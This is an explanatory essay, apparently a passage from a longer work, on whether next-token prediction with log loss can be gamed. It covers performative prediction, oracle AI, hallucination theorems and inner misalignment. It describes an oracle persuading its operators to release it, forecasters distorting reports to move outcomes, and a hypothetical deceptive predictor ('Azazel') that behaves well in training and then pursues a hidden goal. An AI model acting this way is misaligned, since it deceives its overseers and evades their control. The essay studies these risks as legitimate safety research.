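Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes as a method that gives a positive reward for a correct answer and zero otherwise. It has greatly improved models at reasoning, coding and mathematics. Still, Byrnes later argued in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* that most of these models' knowledge comes from imitating text. An estimate in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* helps explain why. A model can gain about 3 bits of information from each token for most of pretraining, whereas a verdict of right or wrong provides at most one bit, however long the answer.

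A small change can still have a large effect. Byrnes imagines a problem that takes 20 correct steps. A model that gets each step right 10% of the time will practically never solve it, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time will solve it in about 36% of attempts. A commenter on the post pointed out that a model's goals might take very little information to specify, so the number of bits is a poor guide to how reinforcement learning affects them. Byrnes called this a reasonable position. So although he and Dearnaley agree that most of a model's knowledge can come from prediction, the finished system may still look for flaws in a score.

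### The argument in steps

In its strongest form, the argument combines the theorem with some facts about pretraining and two claims that need separate support.

1. In pretraining, the score is log loss on the tokens in the text, and training changes the weights only to lower its average. *(Description of the procedure.)*
2. The model's predictions change neither the tokens it has to predict nor the contexts it receives. *(Description of the procedure.)*
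3. When predictions don't affect outcomes, the expected log loss is the entropy of the data plus the average KL divergence between the true probabilities and the predicted ones. *(Theorem.)*
4. A model can therefore lower its expected loss only by reducing that divergence. *(Theorem, applied to steps 1 and 2.)*
5. Log loss is meant to measure how closely a model's predictions match the data distribution. *(Interpretation.)*
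6. Pretraining therefore never rewards gaming, in the sense of a better expected score without better performance at what the score is meant to measure. *(Follows from steps 4 and 5.)*
7. A network acquires only the tendencies that training rewarded, and keeps them when people use it. *(Interpretation, and partly an empirical claim.)*
8. A model trained only in this way will not try to game its score or influence events to make its predictions come true, and if its loss is near the minimum, it will behave about as well as its data. *(Conclusion.)*

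The first four steps hold for ordinary pretraining if "expected loss" means the average over the data distribution rather than over a finite sample. The interpretation of log loss in step 5 is a choice. If developers instead take a low loss as a sign of truthfulness, step 6 no longer follows.

The argument depends more than it may seem to on the claim about tendencies in step 7. Training never rewarded a preference over consequences, but the network could still have one, since a preference that doesn't affect the predictions in training wouldn't raise the loss. janus allows for this by saying that the account applies to a transformer trained on next-token prediction only insofar as the trained network really pursues the training objective. janus adds that if a network did form preferences about the effects of its output, they need not have anything to do with predicting text.

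### Is any exploit just better prediction?

People often summarize the argument by saying that any exploit of log loss is just better prediction. If "better prediction" means "lower log loss", this is true by definition and gives no reassurance. Any exploit of the linear score is likewise just a higher linear score, but the forecaster who claims to be certain of sun is plainly gaming it.

The claim that a lower loss means a better prediction is substantive if "better" means that the stated probabilities are closer to the true ones. It is false for the linear score, but it has been proved for log loss when closeness is measured by KL divergence. By another measure, such as Brier's score, an imperfect prediction with a lower log loss may still be worse.

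The third meaning many people hear, that a better score shows better understanding of the subject, is an empirical claim that is false for some models. For example, the model that used quotation marks to tell "colour" from "color" predicted better without learning anything about colours.

Even the substantive version of the argument holds only if the reward is the expected loss itself. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen found that the scoring rule on the forecasting site Good Judgment Open wasn't proper, and that tournaments on another site, Metaculus, encouraged people to distort their probabilities because only the top few places earned money. The same can happen when the score is log loss. If a prize went to the forecaster with the lower loss on a single day, the overconfident weather forecaster from the earlier table would be gaming it with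 worse predictions. She beats the honest forecaster whenever it is sunny, so she would win the prize seven times out of ten.

### What the argument assumes

Ordinary pretraining comes close to meeting some of the conditions below, but other uses of a predictor may not.

| Assumption | Why the argument needs it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The score is computed from genuine probabilities, fixed before the outcome is seen. | Otherwise the number is not a log loss and the theorem doesn't apply to it. | The stated probabilities may add up to more than 1, or the answer may leak to the model. |
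| 2. The outcome does not depend on the prediction. | The proof keeps the true probabilities fixed while the prediction varies. | A published forecast can change what people do. |
| 3. The model does not choose what it is scored on. | Otherwise it could lower its loss by picking easier material. | A model may generate some of the text that it later has to predict. |
| 4. The data distribution is fixed and is the one met in use. | Accuracy on the training distribution has to carry over to users' requests. | Users may ask about things that the training text never covered. |
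| 5. The loss is near its minimum on that distribution, not only on a sample. | The predictions have to match the true probabilities only at the minimum. | A model may memorise its sample, or predict badly in rare contexts that barely affect the average. |
| 6. Matching the data is what the developers want. | Otherwise a low loss can go with results that nobody wanted. | The text may contain errors, prejudice and lies. |
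| 7. Accurate predictions in training tell us how the model will behave later. | The conclusion is about a model's conduct, and the theorem is only about its predictions. | Two networks may predict alike in training and act differently afterwards. |

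## The case that a predictor gains by changing what it predicts

People usually ask for forecasts so that they can act on them, and their actions may change the outcome. AI safety researchers came to this problem through oracles, proposed AI systems that would only answer questions. They hoped that a powerful system confined in this way couldn't do much harm. But Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, point out that an oracle's answers affect the world, and that a skilled enough oracle might use them to trick or persuade its operators into giving it more control. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, maximises its reward, and can give at least one answer that would eventually lead to its release.

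*Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that an oracle rewarded only for accuracy has an incentive to make events more predictable. The oracle doesn't have to want its freedom to have this incentive. The paper gives the example of a highly trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. If traders believe the forecast, their trades will affect whether it comes true.

Armstrong and O'Rourke built a small model of this effect to test a remedy. They invented 26 companies whose investors and customers respond to an oracle's published profit forecasts. Each company's profit is 70% of what it would have been without a forecast, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore makes 7.8 if the oracle forecasts 6. The only forecast that comes true for this company is 10.5, because $0.7\times6+0.6\times10.5=10.5$. An oracle that minimised its squared error would forecast 10.5,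 and the profit would be three-quarters higher than it would have been without a forecast.

The forecast is accurate in this case only because the developers happened to pick squared error. For a forecast $o$ of a quantity $F$, with higher scores better, $2Fo-o^2$ is just as proper as $-(F-o)^2$. The two scores differ by $F^2$, which doesn't affect the best forecast when the forecaster can't influence $F$. But here the oracle can influence it, since $F=4.2+0.6o$. The first score is then $8.4o+0.2o^2$, which grows without limit as the forecast rises. The accurate forecast of 10.5 scores about 110, while a forecast of 100 scores 2,840 even though the resulting profit is only 64.2.

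### Fixed points and performative optima

A prediction that affects its own target is called performative. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that estimates how likely a loan applicant is to default. If the estimate is high, the bank charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely still. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the aim of the now sizeable literature on the subject as finding models that work well on the data they bring about.

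A prediction may also change how people record the outcome. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* uses the example of software that predicts where crime will be high. Police send extra patrols there and record more crime than they otherwise would have, even if the amount of crime hasn't changed. This affects the software's score in the same way as a real increase in crime would, because the score depends on the recorded outcome.

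Let $f(p)$ be the true probability of an event after a forecaster has reported $p$. If the report has no effect, $f$ is constant, and the best report under any strictly proper rule is that constant. If the report does have an effect, there are two natural candidates for the best report, and they usually differ. One is a fixed point, a report with $f(p)=p$, which is accurate once its own effect is counted. The other is a performative optimum, the report with the best expected score when the outcome is drawn from $f(p)$.

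Perdomo and colleagues define both ideas for models in general. They write $\mathcal D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results when people use a model with parameters $\theta$. The performative optimum minimises

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on a data point $Z$. The parameters appear twice because they determine both the predictions and the data. A performatively stable model has the lowest possible loss on the data that it produces, with those data held fixed. If the model states probabilities and the score is strictly proper, stable predictions are the same as fixed points.

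Their example is a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. For illustration, suppose the chance of heads is $0.70+0.2(p-0.5)$, where $p$ is the forecast, and the forecaster wants the lowest expected squared error. The fixed point is 0.75. If she reports it, her forecast is accurate and her expected error is 0.1875. If she reports 0.833 instead, the chance of heads rises to only 0.767, but her expected error falls to 0.1833. Her report makes the coin slightly easier to predict, which reduces her expected error by more than the inaccuracy adds to it.

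Perdomo and colleagues also proved that stable and optimal models lie close together when the loss and the influence satisfy certain smoothness conditions. But a stable model can be close to the optimal one and still perform much worse. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) includes an example in which the usual methods for finding a stable model converge on the model with the highest performative risk.

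### A forecast that causes a bank run

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study what this does to the incentive for honesty. In one of their examples, a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of whether a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. After a report of $p$, the chance of a run is

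$$f(p)=p-1.5\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

The product is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so these are the fixed points. If the newspaper prints 10%, depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 10%. If it prints 90%, enough of them withdraw their money to make the chance 90%.

The authors use the example to show that several fixed points can exist. It's also a good test of log loss, whose expected value is now

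$$L(p)=-f(p)\ln p-\bigl(1-f(p)\bigr)\ln(1-p).$$

At a report of 0.1, the expected log loss is $-0.1\ln0.1-0.9\ln0.9=0.325$ nats. By symmetry it's also 0.325 at 0.9, while at 0.6 it's 0.673. Among the honest reports, log loss therefore gives the AI no reason to prefer 0.1, after which the bank probably survives, over 0.9, which probably ruins it.

But the AI can do better than any of these. For a report of 0.97,

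$$f(0.97)=0.97-1.5\times0.87\times0.37\times0.07=0.936,$$

and the expected loss is $-0.936\ln0.97-0.064\ln0.03=0.252$. Trying nearby values puts the optimum at about 0.973, where the true chance is 0.937 and the loss is still 0.252. The top-scoring report therefore causes a probable bank run and also overstates how probable it is.

Splitting the loss into entropy and KL divergence, as in the proof that log loss is proper, shows where the gain comes from.

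| Reported chance of a run | True chance after the report | Entropy | KL divergence | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.055 | 0.086 | 0.293 | 0.008 | 0.301 |
| 0.10 (fixed point) | 0.100 | 0.325 | 0 | 0.325 |
| 0.60 (fixed point) | 0.600 | 0.673 | 0 | 0.673 |
| 0.90 (fixed point) | 0.900 | 0.325 | 0 | 0.325 |
| 0.97 | 0.936 | 0.237 | 0.015 | 0.252 |
| 0.99 | 0.943 | 0.218 | 0.053 | 0.271 |

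In the original proof, the report could not change the entropy. Here, moving the report from 0.90 to 0.97 lowers the entropy by 0.088 nats and raises the KL divergence by only 0.015. Beyond about 0.973, raising the report further hardly changes what depositors do, and the KL penalty for overconfidence grows faster than the entropy falls. The expected loss has a similar but shallower dip at about 0.055, where the AI exaggerates the bank's safety.

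This is gaming even if log loss is meant to measure only how closely the stated probabilities match the true ones. The report of 0.97 matches less closely than the report of 0.90 but gets a better score. So the claim that any exploit of log loss is just better prediction is false here, although it holds when outcomes are independent of the report.

Other proper scoring rules don't avoid the problem. Under the Brier score, the AI's best report in this example is 1. It would claim that a run was certain, but a run would follow 94.6% of the time.

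An outsider would find either distortion hard to spot. If the AI repeatedly said 97% in comparable cases and the event happened in 93.7% of them, the gap would exceed two standard errors only after roughly 200 forecasts. An honest 90% would leave no gap, even though that forecast also brings about the run. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* argues that this distinguishes self-fulfilling predictions from other harmful ones, because a good record deflects scrutiny from how people made and used the prediction. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) makes the point formally, with predictors that shape the data while their predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes.

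### Why honest reports are almost never optimal

The bank run depends on an invented function, so it could be a freak case. For two outcomes and log loss, a little calculus shows that it isn't. The slope of the expected loss is

$$L'(p)=\frac{p-f(p)}{p(1-p)}-f'(p)\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The first term is the marginal loss from inaccuracy, and it's zero when the report is accurate. The second comes from the report's effect on the event. At the bank's upper fixed point $f'$ is 0.64, so the slope is $-0.64\ln9=-1.41$, and raising the report from 0.90 to 0.91 lowers the loss by about 0.014 nats. A small exaggeration adds almost no loss from inaccuracy, since the KL divergence grows with the square of the error, while the gain from moving the depositors is proportional to the exaggeration.

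Setting the slope to zero gives the condition that an optimal report strictly between 0 and 1 has to satisfy:

$$p-f(p)=f'(p)\,p(1-p)\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The left side is zero only if $f'(p)$ is zero, meaning that a slight change in the report would not affect the event's probability, or if $p$ is one half. Otherwise, the best report is inaccurate. If raising the report makes the event more likely, the forecaster exaggerates, stating too high a probability when her report is above one half and too low a probability when it is below. If raising the report makes the event less likely, she errs in the opposite direction.

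Oesterheld and colleagues prove general versions of this for any number of outcomes. Their Proposition 1 shows that, for every strictly proper scoring rule and every distribution in which all outcomes are possible, there is some $f$ that has this distribution as its only fixed point, yet another report gets a better expected score. Under this $f$, the true distribution always moves by less than the report does.

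The proof starts from a world in which every prediction fulfils itself completely. Every report is then accurate, and the forecaster scores best by choosing one that makes the outcome more certain. If predictions influence the outcome very slightly less, the scores change only slightly, so she still prefers that report, although it's no longer accurate.

The effect can be large. Suppose that $f(p)=0.6+0.9(p-0.6)$, so that each extra percentage point in the report adds 0.9 points to the true chance. The only fixed point is 0.6, where the log loss is 0.673 nats. The best report is about 0.99, which raises the true chance to 0.951 and lowers the log loss to 0.235 nats. This report is 39 points above the only honest report and 4 points above the resulting true chance.

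By Theorem 2, such cases are typical. The theorem assumes a strictly proper, twice differentiable rule and an $f$ drawn at random from a collection of smooth functions. Roughly, the draw must be spread out enough that no particular combination of value and slope has positive probability. The probability that an optimal report is also a fixed point is then zero. The theorem covers only reports that give every outcome a positive probability, so it doesn't apply to a forecaster who is rightly certain. It also excludes any collection in which $f$ has a positive probability of being flat, which is the ordinary case where the forecast has no effect.

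### How inaccurate the best report can be

Theorem 2 matters more when the errors are larger, and Theorem 3 bounds their size using the strength of the influence. That strength is $L_f$, the largest change in the true distribution per unit change in the report. $L_f$ is 0.9 for the function $f(p)=0.6+0.9(p-0.6)$ above and zero for a forecast of tomorrow's weather. The bound also depends on the scoring rule. With two outcomes, the gap between the reported and the true probability is at most $0.5L_f$ for the Brier score and about $0.22L_f$ for log loss.

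If changing a report shifts the true chance by at most a tenth as much, the best report under log loss is within 2.2 percentage points of the truth, and the best under the Brier score is within 5. If the chance can shift by up to half as much as the report, the limits are 11 and 25 points. A forecaster with little influence who optimises log loss therefore has little reason to lie.

When $L_f$ is below 1, Theorem 4 bounds the distance from the best report to the fixed point by the first bound divided by $1-L_f$. This new bound becomes useless as $L_f$ approaches 1. The paper shows that the best report can then be very accurate but almost as far from the only fixed point as two distributions can be. Checking accuracy alone would therefore not reveal that a forecaster had moved the event from unlikely to nearly certain.

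Whether a better scoring rule could remove the incentive depends on the number of possible outcomes. If there are two, and the prediction's influence has a known limit, we can choose a rule that makes every optimal report as close to the truth as we like. Exponential rules can do this, but they are impractical because the penalty for a given error grows exponentially with the probability of one of the outcomes. If $L_f$ can be as high as 1 and we want errors of at most 5 points, the penalty for a given misstatement near a probability of two-thirds has to be about 28 times the penalty for the same misstatement near one half. If we want errors of at most 1 point, the ratio is about 17 million. An AI trained with such a rule would have almost no reason to get probabilities near one half right. Theorem 6 shows that every rule with this kind of guarantee has the same defect.

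Theorem 7 rules out such a guarantee when there are three or more outcomes. For any proper scoring rule, there is some $f$ within the limit $L_f$ for which every optimal report is inaccurate by more than a certain amount. This result applies to language models, which choose among tens of thousands of tokens. But when the influence is weak, the minimum error that the proof establishes is only about 0.013 times $L_f$, so the theorem isn't evidence that large errors are unavoidable.

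Even if a rule kept every report close to a fixed point, the forecaster would still prefer some fixed points to others. The expected score of an honest report is a convex function of the report, so a fixed point that lies between others never has the best score. In the bank run, no strictly proper rule would make 0.6 the best-scoring of the three honest forecasts, even if the public would choose it.

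To measure the errors in less hand-picked cases, Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations with Brier's score. For events with five possible outcomes, they generated 1,000 random linear functions $f$ and searched for the best report under each. The search did not finish in time for 52 of them. For the other 948, the straight-line distance between the five reported probabilities and the five true ones averaged 0.10. The median was 0.076, and a quarter of the distances were above 0.138. A forecaster who put 7 percentage points too much on one outcome and 7 too little on another would be at a distance of about 0.10.

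The paper concludes that errors of more than 5 to 10% were common in its toy setting. How common they would be elsewhere depends on how much real forecasts influence outcomes, and the random functions weren't based on data about that. The experiments also used the Brier score, for which the two-outcome limit is more than twice that of log loss. The paper also repeats the two-outcome simulations with log loss, and there the errors were smaller in percentage points but still large in odds for events that were almost certain or almost impossible.

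The further the fixed point was from giving all five outcomes equal chances, the less accurate the best report tended to be, with a correlation of 0.41. The correlation between the strength of the influence and inaccuracy was slightly weaker, at 0.31.

### Forecasts that attract the outcome or repel it

A year earlier, Chan (2022) had studied two ways a forecast can influence a yes-or-no event in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*. In the "drift" model, the true probability moves part of the way towards the forecast. For instance, a prediction of high inflation may lead people to buy early and so push prices up. In the "reversion" model, extreme forecasts pull the probability back towards one half. If a forecaster says a candidate is almost certain to win, some of the candidate's supporters may stay at home.

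Chan also lets the user audit the forecaster and penalize misreporting, with an expected penalty that rises with the distance between the forecast and the original probability. He proves that for every strictly proper rule, however large the penalty for failing an audit, reporting the original probability still isn't optimal in either model unless that probability is 0, one half or 1. The reason is again that a very small misstatement adds almost nothing to the expected penalty but brings a gain proportional to its size.

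Audits do make the misstatement smaller. Chan gives an exact formula for the best forecast under drift with a quadratic score. If the original probability is 0.70 and moves a fifth of the way towards the forecast, the forecaster does best without audits to say 0.767, which makes the true chance 0.713. If the expected penalty from an audit equals the square of the misstatement, the best forecast is 0.725, and if the penalty is five times as high, it is about 0.707. A user may be able to impose such a penalty on a bank by demanding its records, but Chan says it's unclear how anyone would do this to an algorithm. An audit also requires that somebody can find out the original probability.

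Chan found that under reversion, forecasters shade their reports towards one half. Part of this shading is honest by the fixed-point standard. Suppose a candidate's chance is 0.90 if nobody publishes a forecast. According to Chan's formula, publishing 0.90 would cut the chance to 0.644. The fixed point, a forecast that remains accurate once published, is about 0.777. Without audits, log loss is lowest at a report of about 0.71, which makes the true chance 0.83. The forecaster understates the candidate's chance to keep it high, but only the shading from 0.777 to 0.71 is inaccuracy that log loss rewards.

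Chan's simulations compared quadratic, spherical and logarithmic scores. Under reversion, the logarithmic score produced forecasts further from the original probability than the other two. Under drift, none of the three was best in every case. A user who doesn't know how people will respond to a forecast therefore can't reliably pick the rule that leads to the least manipulation.

### What the examples assume about the forecaster

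The proof that log loss is strictly proper still holds, because the theorem included McCarthy's condition that the forecaster can't influence the event from the start. The examples refute the broader claim that a proper score rewards honesty in all circumstances, including when people act on the forecast. The argument that a next-token predictor has nothing to game fails at its second step, the claim that predictions leave the tokens and contexts unchanged.

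In ordinary pretraining that step still holds, so $f$ is constant, $f'$ is zero, and the condition for an optimal report reduces to $p=f(p)$. The bank run example applies when developers score a model on events that happen after people have read its forecasts.

Even then, the theorems describe an expert who knows how the world will respond to every possible report and chooses the one with the best expected score. Gradient descent may not produce such an expert. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that an AI trained only on historical data may never learn to take its own effects into account, and some training procedures settle on fixed points instead of performative optima. In the bank run, a report of 0.97 would get the best score, but a trained model will make that report only if its training leads it to do so.

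## The case that accurate prediction can still be the wrong goal

A model trained on existing text cannot influence the text it predicts, so the theorem about log loss applies in full. Some critics accept this but still think such a model may be unsafe, however low its loss. They object to the target, because developers want useful and truthful output, whereas pretraining only moves a model towards matching the text they happened to collect.

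*Inner Misalignment in "Simulator" LLMs* gives a simple example. A model that has only been pretrained is prompted with "How do we solve world hunger?" and continues with twenty more hard questions, such as how to address climate change. That may well be an accurate prediction, since a question like this often heads a list of similar ones. The post treats it as a failure of outer alignment, meaning that the objective developers set is not the one they want. Inner alignment concerns whether the trained system pursues the objective developers set.

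Log loss can even penalise a truthful answer. Suppose 30% of texts that reach a certain point go on to repeat a medical myth. A model that gives the myth a probability of 30% has the lowest possible expected loss there, and a model that gives it only 1% has an average loss 0.78 nats higher. As with the sentence about the professor, the first model's low loss counts as gaming only if someone reads it as a sign of truthfulness.

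### False statements from true data

A model trained only on true text can still generate false statements. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves this for an idealised, unchanging world in which every training document is true and contains at most one fact. The model generates text without a prompt, and any false statement in that text counts as a hallucination.

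The proof concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from a rule. Kalai and Vempala's example is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. Publication dates are also arbitrary, as *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out, and a model can learn them only by seeing them in text. The proof doesn't cover systematic facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523, which follow from rules.

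1. *Some true statements are missing from the training text.* Suppose the text consists of a million posts about lunches, and half of them describe a lunch that no other post mentions. About half of all future posts will then describe a lunch that the model has never met. This is the Good–Turing estimate. To see why it works, take one post at random out of the million and treat it as the next to arrive. Its lunch is new to the remaining posts exactly when it occurred only once.
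2. *A calibrated model leaves room for the missing statements.* Calibration here applies to whole statements and not to tokens. Among the statements that the model generates with a given probability, the average true probability has to be the same number. Since new lunches make up half of future posts, the model has to give at least about half of its probability to lunches it has never met.
3. *The model cannot tell which unseen statements are true.* Kalai and Vempala assume that, given the training text, all unseen lunches are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency.
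4. *Nearly all unseen statements are false.* For every lunch that somebody ate, there are vast numbers of plausible lunches that nobody ate. Almost all of the probability from step 2 therefore goes to falsehoods.

The exact result is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{hallucination rate}\;\ge\;\widehat{MF}-\mathrm{Mis}-\frac{3e^{-s}}{\delta}-\sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $\widehat{MF}$ is the number of facts that occur exactly once divided by the number of documents $n$, $\mathrm{Mis}$ measures how far the model is from calibration, and $e^{-s}$ is an upper limit on the ratio of true statements to false ones. In the lunch example, $\widehat{MF}$ is 0.5 and $n$ is a million. If there are a million falsehoods for each truth and $\delta$ is 0.01, the last two terms add up to less than 0.007. A perfectly calibrated model would then state a falsehood at least 49% of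 the time.

This is consistent with the theorem about log loss. A model that matched the data distribution exactly would never hallucinate in this world, because the distribution contains only true statements. But no training method could find that distribution from a million posts, except by luck. The bound therefore applies to models that are as good as the available data allow, not to the theoretical optimum.

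Log loss does not reward such a model for being more cautious. If one model gives unseen lunches half of its probability and another, otherwise identical, gives them only 1%, the second produces a falsehood about 1% of the time and the first nearly 50% of the time. Yet the second model's average loss is 1.61 nats per post higher, because half of the new posts describe lunches that it gave very little probability. The first model gets its lower loss without gaming the score, since its probabilities correctly reflect how little the training text reveals about new lunches. The falsehoods appear when a program samples one of those lunches and a reader takes the result as a claim.

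Kalai and Vempala argue that hallucination is not inevitable, because developers can reduce it after pretraining by accepting worse calibration. Their paper reprints OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was better calibrated on a multiple-choice exam before reinforcement learning than afterwards. The charts show ordinary calibration on exam answers, so they only loosely support a theorem about generated statements. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) describes a more direct test, which reduced hallucination by deliberately miscalibrating a model so that it concentrated probability on facts it had learned well.

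The theorem explains fewer of the familiar errors than the paper's title suggests. One such error is inventing references, as in the case of the lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting legal research with made-up cases. But references usually appear many times in a large body of text. Even a paper that nobody cites tends to turn up on its author's website and in several indexes. The share of references that occur only once should therefore be small, and Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical need for a model to invent them. They suggest that limited network capacity might be one cause of these errors.

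The bound also depends heavily on the assumption that unseen facts have the same expected frequency. Without it, the third term grows in proportion to the number of documents. In the lunch example, the term would rise from 0.0003 to 300, and the bound would be uninformative. Bringing it down to 0.01 would require about 30 billion falsehoods for every truth. For this reason, *Innovation* (2026) separates the conclusion that a calibrated model must hallucinate at all, which requires the missing share of facts to exceed the error term, from the conclusion that it hallucinates at roughly the rate of the missing share.

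### Predicting what a malign AI would write

The next worry is about using prompts to get work beyond what people are likely to produce. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. For a language model, the "camera" is the process that produces its training text. The model uses the prompt as evidence of what kind of situation would have produced such a text, and predicts how the text continues.

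Hubinger and colleagues tried two prompts on GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI. When the prompt was the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that there was no single solution. When the title also presented the document as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model wrote a report with a purported full solution. Hubinger and colleagues hope that careful prompts like this could get useful research from a more capable predictor.

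The better the work requested in a prompt, the less likely it is that a human wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 the players would have been exceptional humans, but by 2022 at least one would almost certainly have been a computer. If a prompt describes a complete solution to a problem that people are nowhere near solving, an accurate predictor may assign a high probability to an AI having written it. If that AI might be malign, the best prediction could be a text designed to manipulate its readers.

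Bayes' rule shows how quickly this can happen. Let $q$ be the probability, according to the model, that a malign superintelligence already exists, and let $h$ be the chance that people would produce the requested text if there were none. Suppose that such an AI would certainly arrange for the text to appear. Given the text, the probability that the AI is behind it is

$$\frac{q}{q+(1-q)h}.$$

If $q$ is one in ten thousand and $h$ is one in a hundred, this comes to about 1%. If the request is more ambitious and $h$ is one in a million, it rises to 99%.

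This can be dangerous even if the predictor isn't superintelligent and no malign AI exists. Hubinger and colleagues compare the predictor to a human researcher who sincerely tries to do whatever a malign superintelligence would do. It would be unwise to trust that researcher's advice, even though the researcher is only human.

Hubinger and colleagues consider several remedies. A prompt could describe a world where AI has fallen behind, perhaps because a disaster destroyed the factories that make computer chips. This lowers the chance that somebody builds a malign AI later, but not the chance that one already exists, so $q$ sets a floor on the risk. Developers could train a model only on older text, from a time when $q$ was lower, though the model would be less capable. Or they could ask the model only for what a group of very able people could achieve in, say, five years. Hubinger and colleagues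 think that careful prompting may be safe up to about that level but not beyond it.

The evidence that models make such inferences was thin when the paper appeared. GPT-3.5 ended one essay on the future of AI by attributing it to "an AI writer", but the paper acknowledges that training after pretraining may have taught the model to describe itself as an AI. The model also seemed to write as if it were the present even when the prompt gave a future date. And the argument assumes that the predictor stays accurate on prompts unlike anything in its data, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

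If the argument is right, the model still isn't gaming log loss. It correctly predicts a text that nobody should have asked for.

### Whether a perfect predictor would be safe

A related debate is about whether prediction is "outer aligned at optimum", meaning that a system with the best possible performance on the objective would do what its developers want. The main objection is based on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that averages the predictions of every computer program that could have generated the data so far, with more weight on shorter programs. The weights before any data arrive are called the universal prior.

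According to the objection, this prior is malign. Some of the programs describe whole universes, and intelligent beings in those universes might run simulations that reproduce our data exactly up to some moment and then depart from it. If these programs have enough weight, the beings can influence the predictions by choosing what happens next in their simulations. Log loss on past data can't rule these programs out, because two programs that gave the same probability to every past token have the same loss, and the ratio of their weights stays the same as in the prior.

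Defenders of prediction reply that this misdescribes the optimum. If optimal performance means the lowest loss on the data the system actually encounters, a system that expects an intervention that never comes has not performed optimally. The malign prior would then be a problem of inner alignment, because training has failed to produce the predictor the objective specifies. Critics answer that nobody can tell from inside whether the world is a simulation, so this definition requires the system to assume that it isn't. Defenders respond that unlimited data would reveal any simulators who intervened, though they agree that no real training set is unlimited.

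Much of this disagreement is about terms, since both sides accept that a predictor trained on finite data could go wrong in this way. The theorem supports the defenders' point that, by the standard of log loss, this is simply an error on new data and not gaming. Suppose a predictor gives 90% of its weight to programs that are certain of an intervention, and the ordinary next token arrives instead. It gave that token a probability of at most 10%, so it loses at least 2.30 nats. But one such error could do great harm before any further training corrected it.

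Hubinger and colleagues call the same danger "anthropic capture", and they doubt that prompts can prevent it, because whatever a prompt describes could also happen in a simulation. They would prefer a predictor that has a fixed idea of the physical process that collects its data and would therefore give no weight to simulated sources. They think researchers would probably need tools for inspecting the network's internals to be confident that they had such a predictor.

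### Good predictions from a system with other aims

All of this assumes that the trained system is simply a predictor, but two networks can state the same probabilities for different reasons.

*Inner Misalignment in “Simulator” LLMs* illustrates this with a deliberately colourful story, in which training is a search through computer programs with a preference for simple ones. The search finds a program that simulates a demon, Azazel, tells him that he is inside a language model, shows him the text so far and outputs whatever he chooses. Azazel wants ten trillion paperclips. He realises that the search will discard the program if he predicts badly, so he predicts as well as he can. Once people rely on the model for important decisions, he works out from the prompts that training is over and starts to pursue paperclips. Until then his log loss is as low as an honest predictor's, so nobody could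 tell the two apart by examining the loss.

One commenter objected that Azazel doesn't seem simple, because a program that just predicts text should almost always be simpler than one that simulates a genius with another goal who then decides to predict text. Hubinger and colleagues develop a similar argument. Any system that predicts well needs a detailed model of the world, whatever its aim. Specifying the aim "minimise the log loss on the next token" takes very little additional information, whereas "satisfy human preferences" takes a great deal, because somebody has to say what counts as a preference and how to weigh it. A hidden aim might therefore be simpler than satisfying human preferences, but it is not clearly simpler than prediction, so they regard prediction as the easiest objective they know of to instil in a model.

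They add that pretraining doesn't directly reward concern for the long term, which a deceptive system would need, and that knowing about its own situation only slightly helps a model predict text. But they see weaknesses in their own case. A predictor has to represent how its data were collected, including what would count as data in unfamiliar circumstances, and this may take more information than representing the objective alone. "Do whatever brings the most power" might be a shorter instruction that gives the same predictions during training. Predicting human writing well also requires some ability to represent long-term planning, because people plan. Further training, especially reinforcement learning, might lead the model to use that ability when choosing its own outputs.

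Other commenters questioned the picture of training as a search, because gradient descent adjusts one network step by step rather than drawing whole programs at random until one has a low loss. One thought that language models probably work more like a huge table of shallow patterns than like a planner. Another gave a 75% chance that networks like GPT, without further training, don't tend to develop agents with goals of their own. A third replied that a network too simple to contain a planner may also be too simple for the research that people hope such models will do. These are guesses about networks that nobody understands well.

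Log loss doesn't reward a hidden aim but, as janus acknowledged, it doesn't penalize one either if the predictions stay the same. A small network that used part of its capacity for scheming would probably predict slightly worse, so training would discourage scheming somewhat, but this effect would weaken as networks grew. Because Azazel's predictions really are good, he wouldn't be gaming log loss as a measure of prediction, but he would be gaming it if developers used a low loss to test whether the model was safe to trust.

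### Traits that nobody meant to teach

Experiments from 2025 show that training a model with log loss can change its behaviour in situations very different from the examples it is scored on. The experiments used supervised fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further to predict the answers in a set of examples.

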